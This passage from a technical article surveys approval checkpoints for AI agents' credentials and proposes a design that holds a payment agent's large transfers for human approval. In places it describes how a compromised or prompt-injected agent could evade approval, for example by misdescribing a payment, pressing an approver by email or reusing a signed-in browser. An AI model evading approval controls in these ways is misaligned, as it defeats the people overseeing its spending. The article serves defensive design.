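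Microsoft has a similar checkpoint in Azure DevOps, its service for building and deploying software. Teams have long been able to attach an approval to a service connection, the stored link through which an automated job reaches a cloud account. Any job that uses the connection then waits for a named person to approve it. The rule applies only within Azure DevOps, so a program that signs in to Entra by another route isn't subject to it.

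### Okta, AWS and Google Cloud

Okta owns Auth0, but Auth0's CIBA service doesn't add a human decision to the tokens that a program obtains under its own identity.

AWS has offered manual approval in CodePipeline, its deployment service, since 2016. The pipeline stops at a chosen point until someone with the right permission approves or rejects it, and by default an unanswered request fails after seven days. The permission to approve is an ordinary AWS permission, so an administrator could give it to a program by mistake. As with GitHub, the hold applies to deployments, not to a program's ordinary requests for credentials.

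Google Cloud is closer to Microsoft's new approach. Its Privileged Access Manager, launched in 2024, grants temporary roles and can require a named approver to agree first. Service accounts, Google's identities for programs, can request these roles, according to Google's documentation. An ordinary script could therefore wait for a person's approval without being classified as an AI agent, though the developer has to write the request into the script. As with PIM, the approval grants a role for a set period, so a person doesn't approve each payment the script then sends.

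### What each system holds, as of early December 2026

| System | Date and status | What waits | Who approves | How long the grant lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced 19 October 2026, reportedly in private preview | A higher-impact action by an agent whose risk has risen | A "verified" person, whose role is unclear | Unclear |
| Dynamic Permissions | Announced 19 October 2026, partial preview by 17 November | An agent's access for one task, in the announced design | A person, for higher-impact actions | Until the task ends, in the announced design |
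| PIM for AI agents | Preview since 17 November 2026 | A temporary role | Approvers chosen by an administrator, unless the company's software approves automatically | The activation period, which is eight hours in Microsoft's sample for users |
| GitHub required reviewers | Since December 2020 | A job and the secrets it needs | One of up to six named people or groups | One job, plus the life of any credential it obtains |
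| Vault control groups | Since 2018, enterprise version | The release of a stored secret | Members of a named group, which can include programs | As long as the secret works |
| AWS CodePipeline | Since 2016 | The next stage of a deployment | Anyone with the approval permission | One run of the pipeline |
| Google Privileged Access Manager | Since 2024 | A temporary role | Named approvers | The period granted |

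## What would an approval requirement for agent identities have to specify?

To control the $48,000 payment itself, and not just the agent's role for the morning, an identity platform would have to withhold a token that works only for that payment until somebody approves the payment. This policy outcome could be called a challenge grant, because the approval is a challenge that must be met before the platform grants the token.

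The following challenge grant for the payment agent is a hypothetical design. It uses parts of drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the OpenID Foundation, mostly in 2026. Some of its details are choices the drafts leave open, and another company could reasonably choose differently.

### A token for one payment

When the invoice arrives overnight, the agent's software sends a token request like this:

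```text
POST /token

grant_type            = client_credentials
client_assertion      = (proof of the agent's identity)
authorization_details = (supplier, account, amount, currency, invoice)
completion_mode       = deferred
```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. **The platform applies its policy.** The agent may make payments up to $1,000 by itself, so the platform holds this one.
2. **The platform answers "pending".** It gives the agent's software a code for collecting the result.
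3. **An approver in finance sees the payment.** The platform shows the supplier, account, amount and invoice number.
4. **The platform issues a token or refuses.** After an approval, it checks its policy again and issues a token limited to this payment. After a refusal or a missed deadline, it issues nothing.
5. **The payment service checks the token.** It compares the payment with the approved details, marks the token as used and sends the money.

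Programs acting under their own identity can already describe an action this precisely. *OAuth Client Challenge Protocol* (Kahrer, 2026) includes an example client credentials request that specifies the payee, the account and the amount, €123.50.

As with CIBA, the design fails if the agent can get the same permission another way. So the administrator has to remove large payments from the agent's standing permission, and the service has to refuse them unless the agent presents an approved token.

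Only the service can make the token single-use, because the platform has no record of what happens after it issues the token. But if the connection drops just after the service marks the token as used, the agent's software will retry with a token that no longer works. The service should recognise the repeated idempotency key and return the stored result, so that the software doesn't ask the manager to approve a payment that has already gone out.

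### How the agent learns that it must wait

OAuth's client credentials grant has no standard way to tell the software that its request is pending. *Deferred Token Response* (Jacobsen, de Oliveira Niero and Gerber, 2026) proposes one that any type of token request could use. The platform returns the error `authorization_pending` with a "deferral code", the code's lifetime and a polling interval. In the draft's example, the code lasts three hours and the software may ask for the result once a minute. The platform can also notify the software when a result is ready, but the notification contains no token, so the software still has to collect the token itself.

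Jacobsen and colleagues explain that CIBA, the standard for asking a person for approval on another device, can't do this job because it starts with the software naming a user to contact. In their design, the software makes its normal request, and the platform decides whether to defer it and whom to ask.

The software has to opt in with the `completion_mode` field, because older agents would treat the new answer as a failure. If a request doesn't opt in, the platform must either complete it immediately or return an error. For a large payment it should return an error, which has the same effect as today's block. An administrator could then turn on the requirement before all developers had updated their agents, but older agents couldn't make large payments until they were updated.

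While an agent waits for approval, its software can send a separate request without the opt-in and get an ordinary token to continue other work, such as reading invoices.

### Who describes the payment

In this design, the agent's software writes the description that the manager sees. The token contains the same description, which limits the danger. If a compromised agent describes a $480 payment to get an easy approval, the token it receives authorizes only a $480 payment.

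The protection covers only the fields the service checks. Suppose the manager reads "Northgate Paper" but the service compares only the account number and the amount. The agent's software could then pair that name with a thief's account. The service therefore has to check every field the manager relied on, and the platform should not display free text from the model.

The payment service could write the description instead. In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), the service signs a statement of the exact operation, and the agent must pass it on unchanged. The signature exposes any alteration. The service can also include a signed reason for requiring approval, such as a recent change to the supplier's bank details. This approach is safer, but it works only with services that support it.

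### Who approves

The agent's sponsor is an obvious candidate for approver, but may work in IT and be unable to tell whether the company owes Northgate Paper $48,000. The sponsor is a better choice for approving requests to expand the agent's general permissions.

An agent's user can sensibly approve actions on their own property, such as sending an email from their account. The overnight invoice has no such user. A clerk may be there during the day, but may have no authority over the company's money.

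That leaves the owner of the resource, which for a payment means whoever controls the account. In the design, the payment service registers a group of approvers with the platform, perhaps with a more senior group for payments above $100,000. Using a group means approval doesn't depend on one manager who may be on holiday. The agent's software cannot influence who is asked.

The agent also doesn't need to know who is reviewing its request. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) lets a system report which approvers it is waiting for, but advises privacy controls on that information. Withholding the approver's identity also improves security if the agent can send email, because planted instructions could make it write to the approver and press for a quick answer.

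### Keeping the requester out of the approval

As with PIM, no workload identity or agent's user account should be able to approve a request. The platform should also exclude the person who asked for the payment, so if the clerk tells the agent to pay, someone else has to approve, even if the clerk belongs to the approver group. It should also exclude anyone who can change the agent's code or instructions, since that person could cause the request without appearing in it.

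An agent might also use a browser where a manager is already signed in. The platform can prevent this by requiring a new login on a device the agent can't reach. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes a similar safeguard for a support agent that emails customers. An employee must sign in to Entra again shortly before approving a message, and the software checks that the login belongs to the employee running the session. Employees in that build approve messages from their own sessions, which is reasonable for replies to customers, but a large payment needs a second person.

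### When nobody answers

The design gives the finance group until the end of the next working day to respond. Halfway through, the platform sends the request to a second group, and it denies the request if nobody has responded by the deadline. An agent that polled once a minute for 24 hours would contact the platform 1,440 times about one invoice, so a longer interval or a notification makes more sense for slow decisions.

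The platform also needs a deadline for collecting an approved token. The draft by Jacobsen and colleagues is inconsistent on this point. It requires the platform to reject a deferral code once its lifetime ends, but its list of checks applies that limit only to requests that are still pending. If approved requests are exempt, an agent that had been offline could collect Monday's approval on Thursday. The design therefore cancels an approval that the agent hasn't collected within 15 minutes.

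Facts can also change while an approval is pending. An administrator may block the agent while the manager is reading the invoice. Under McGuinness's profile, an approval doesn't permit anything by itself. The system that enforced the original refusal has to query the policy engine again, and the engine can still deny the request.

The agent's software should cancel the request if a clerk pays the invoice by hand. Under the deferred response draft, a cancellation overrides the manager's approval if the software hasn't yet collected the token. A developer should first confirm that the platform supports cancellation, because a platform that doesn't will return the same success message and leave the request open.

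### Carrying an approval through a chain of agents

Suppose the clerk asks a general office assistant to pay the month's invoices. The assistant passes the work to an accounts agent, which asks the payment agent to send the money. Olivier, who co-chairs the OpenID Foundation's working group on authorisation, warns that agents with delegated access are prone to "confused deputy" failures, in which an attacker tricks one component into misusing its authority. The payment agent could fail in this way because it has permission to pay but may be unable to tell whether the accounts agent is acting on a real invoice.

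The approver should therefore see the whole chain. In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) proposes recording the agent that performs the action in one field of a token and the person or program it acts for in another. McGuinness's profile can record a longer chain, with each actor nested inside the next. McGuinness warns that the receiving system must not base decisions on that record without verifying it independently, because the record comes from the software making the request.

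The request has to reach the platform intact. Under the draft by Rosomakho and colleagues, intermediate agents may relay the service's signed statement but can't rewrite it or replace it with a summary. The platform may approve less than the service described, but not more. If the statement names the agent that attempted the payment, the resulting token must be tied to that agent, so the assistant couldn't get an approval for one agent and give it to another.

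A company also has to choose where in the chain to require approval. According to the notes on Microsoft's SPIFFE prototype, an agent that calls another agent first requests a token for it, and Conditional Access evaluates that request. A platform could therefore pause for approval at every handover. But if it paused at all three steps, people would have to answer three prompts for one payment, and the earlier approvers might not yet have an amount or a payee to judge. The design requires approval once, at the payment, and applies only automatic rules to the handovers.

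Chains that cross company boundaries need trust between identity platforms. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes an IETF specification for this. The agent's software exchanges its token for a short-lived grant, then presents the grant to the other company's platform, which issues its own token. A related draft removes internal details from the grant before it leaves the company. A bank would then learn that the company took responsibility for the payment but wouldn't see the names of its internal agents, so the company would have to keep its own record of them.

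### The proposals and their status

The drafts cover most of the mechanics, but they leave the choice of approver to each organisation. Rosomakho and colleagues assign it to the platform's local policy, and McGuinness excludes approval policies and the approver's inbox from the profile. This is sensible because companies divide authority differently. However, two platforms could both follow the standards while only one let sponsors approve payments.

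The profile's main contribution is "deny, but escalate", a term McGuinness uses in *authorization denied is no longer enough*. A policy engine denies the action and returns evidence of exactly what it denied. The software submits that evidence with its request for approval, so an approval for one action can't later be used for another. *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) would connect this to identity platforms by letting a platform query an outside policy engine to decide whether to issue a token.

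In Kahrer's approach, the platform instead demands more proof from the agent's software itself, such as a mandate the user signed in advance. This suits an unattended agent because nobody has to be awake. But the user would have signed the mandate before the invoice arrived, so it is closer to a standing permission than to a decision about this payment.

Some proposals would replace more of OAuth. *AAuth* (2025), an early draft that expired in November 2025, had the agent wait for its token while a user approved the request. *AAuth* (2026), a protocol with the same name, distinguishes requests where the agent must send a user to a web page from those where the server obtains approval itself, and the second kind would work at two in the morning. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) covers authenticated human consent and ways to narrow an agent's authority as it delegates work, but excludes payments.

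COAZ is the relevant proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) explains that it translates an operation in another system into a question for a policy engine. A policy could then depend on the operation as well as the caller. MCP's existing elicitation feature doesn't select an independent approver.

| Proposal | Choices it settles | Status |
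|---|---|---|
| Transaction challenge, by Rosomakho and colleagues | Who describes the action, how software waits, what the token permits, how agents relay the request | Individual IETF draft, due to expire on 27 December 2026 |
| Deferred token response, by Jacobsen and colleagues | How software waits, collects the result and cancels | Individual IETF draft, due to expire on 25 December 2026 |
| Client challenge, by Kahrer | How a platform demands more proof from the software | Individual IETF draft of May 2026, with an expiry date of 20 November |
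| Approval profile, by McGuinness | How a refusal becomes a request, and how the approval stays tied to it | OpenID Foundation working group draft since June 2026 |
| COAZ, described by Tulshibagwale and Olivier | How a policy engine learns about the operation | OpenID Foundation working group draft since June 2026 |
| Agent transaction tokens, by Raut | How a token names the acting agent and whom it acts for | Individual IETF draft of May 2026, with an expiry date of 23 November |
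| DAAP, by Kumar | How a person consents and how agents narrow delegated authority | Individual IETF draft, due to expire on 3 March 2027 |
| Identity chaining, described by DeCock | How identity and permissions cross company boundaries | Approved by the IETF's steering group by August 2026, on track to become a proposed standard |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. The approval profile and COAZ are also still drafts, but they have got further in their own organisation. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that its working group had adopted both.

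The IETF's OAuth group has more proposals than it can review. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. The chair responded that the group would put its existing documents first, and that new ones needed public discussion and people willing to deploy them. Another participant complained that authors were offering solutions before the group had agreed on the problem. The IETF's materials for its July meeting (2026) list slides on the transaction challenge, the client challenge and the deferred response, so all three at least reached the agenda.

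Protocols may be deployed before there is agreement on them. At the June session, Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, reported three deployments of the newer AAuth and four more on the way. MCP's maintainers filter proposals more strictly. A participant from the project said they publish a list of priorities and don't work on proposals outside it.

### Which layer should hold the payment

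The argument for putting the checkpoint in the identity platform is that the platform issues the credential, so the checkpoint covers agents built on any framework. The administrator also doesn't have to trust each developer's work. In Microsoft's prototype, an administrator's block applies even when the developer's own rules would allow the request.

Critics can object that the platform receives token requests but does not observe the actions themselves. The `authorization_details` field largely answers this objection for payments, because a few fields can describe a payment completely. It helps less when an agent has a shell, because a command's effect may depend on files the platform has no access to. The platform also has little information about what led to the request. The software that Stevens describes tracks whether a session has read untrusted content and whether it has read sensitive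 data, and uses this to allow, hold or refuse each tool call. An identity platform would need the framework to report those facts, and a compromised framework could report them falsely.

Sending the details to the platform also reduces privacy, since the identity provider would learn whom the company pays and how much. Rosomakho and colleagues allow the token to contain a reference to a record at the service instead of the full details. The approver still has to see the payment, which the company could show on the service's own page.

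Delay is usually a minor problem. The manager takes as long to decide wherever the checkpoint is, and routine requests don't wait for a decision. With a polling interval of one minute, the platform adds about 30 seconds on average after the decision, which hardly matters for an invoice due next week. The delay could matter when an agent has to shut down a failing machine, so that action may need an exception, with a review afterwards.

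The worry that the platform becomes a single point of failure is harder to answer. Agents already depend on the platform, but a token that lasts an hour lets an agent keep working through a short outage. If every large payment needs its own token, large payments stop as soon as the platform goes down. A company can accept that for invoices and let a manager pay urgent ones through the bank's website. It should not configure the service to approve payments automatically during an outage, because an attacker could then cause an outage to get a forged invoice paid.

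Concentrating approvals in the identity platform also makes it a better target for attackers. Someone who could edit the approver group might release payments across the whole company. The payment service should therefore keep its own daily limit, which the platform's administrators can't change.

Finally, another layer could mean more prompts. If the framework, the platform and the bank each request approval for twelve invoices, people will answer 36 requests, which can cause approval fatigue. The remedy is to have one layer request approval and the others check the evidence. The profile by McGuinness also allows software to bundle several actions into one request, so the manager could review all twelve invoices on one screen. That would reduce interruptions, but the forged invoice might be harder to notice among eleven genuine ones.

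### A service that demands an approved token

The framework, the platform and the service each have something the others lack. Rosomakho and colleagues divide the work between them, and the payment agent would use their design like this:

1. The agent sends the $48,000 payment to the service with its ordinary token.
2. The service refuses, returning a signed description of the payment and the address of the platform that can approve it.
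3. The framework saves the agent's state, and the software running the agent forwards the description to the platform.
4. The platform checks the signature, chooses an approver and answers "pending".
5. After the approval, the software collects a short-lived token for that payment.
6. The agent sends the payment again with the new token, and the service checks that the two match.

The service decides which payments need approval, so the platform doesn't need a rule about amounts. The service can require approval for a $900 payment to a new account and allow a $5,000 payment to a long-standing supplier without it. The approver can be someone other than the person or program named in the original token. This avoids the difficulty with CIBA, where the token normally belongs to the manager. DeCock, whose employer sells identity software, considers the service's role the main improvement. The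 service can't verify a confirmation that is handled by the agent's own framework.

| | Framework asks | Platform asks | Service demands an approved token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the payment's description | The tool call | The agent's software | The payment service |
| An agent built on another framework | Can pay without approval if it has a working credential | Needs approval if the service accepts only suitable tokens | Needs approval |
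| What the company has to change | Each agent | The platform, the agents' software and the service's checks | The platform, the agents' software and the service |
| An outside bank that changes nothing | Works, but the bank can't verify the approval | Works only if the bank accepts the platform's tokens, and can't limit them to one payment | Doesn't work |

The combined design requires the most cooperation. The service has to recognise a risky action, sign the description and remember which tokens it has accepted. The agent's software has to declare that it can handle the new refusal, because the service shouldn't send one otherwise. If an agent can't handle the refusal, its payment should just fail.

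An outside bank is unlikely to support any of this soon. But a company could keep the bank's credential in its own small payment service and have that service require the approved token. The requirement would then apply to every agent in the company, whichever framework it used, as long as no agent could read another copy of the credential.
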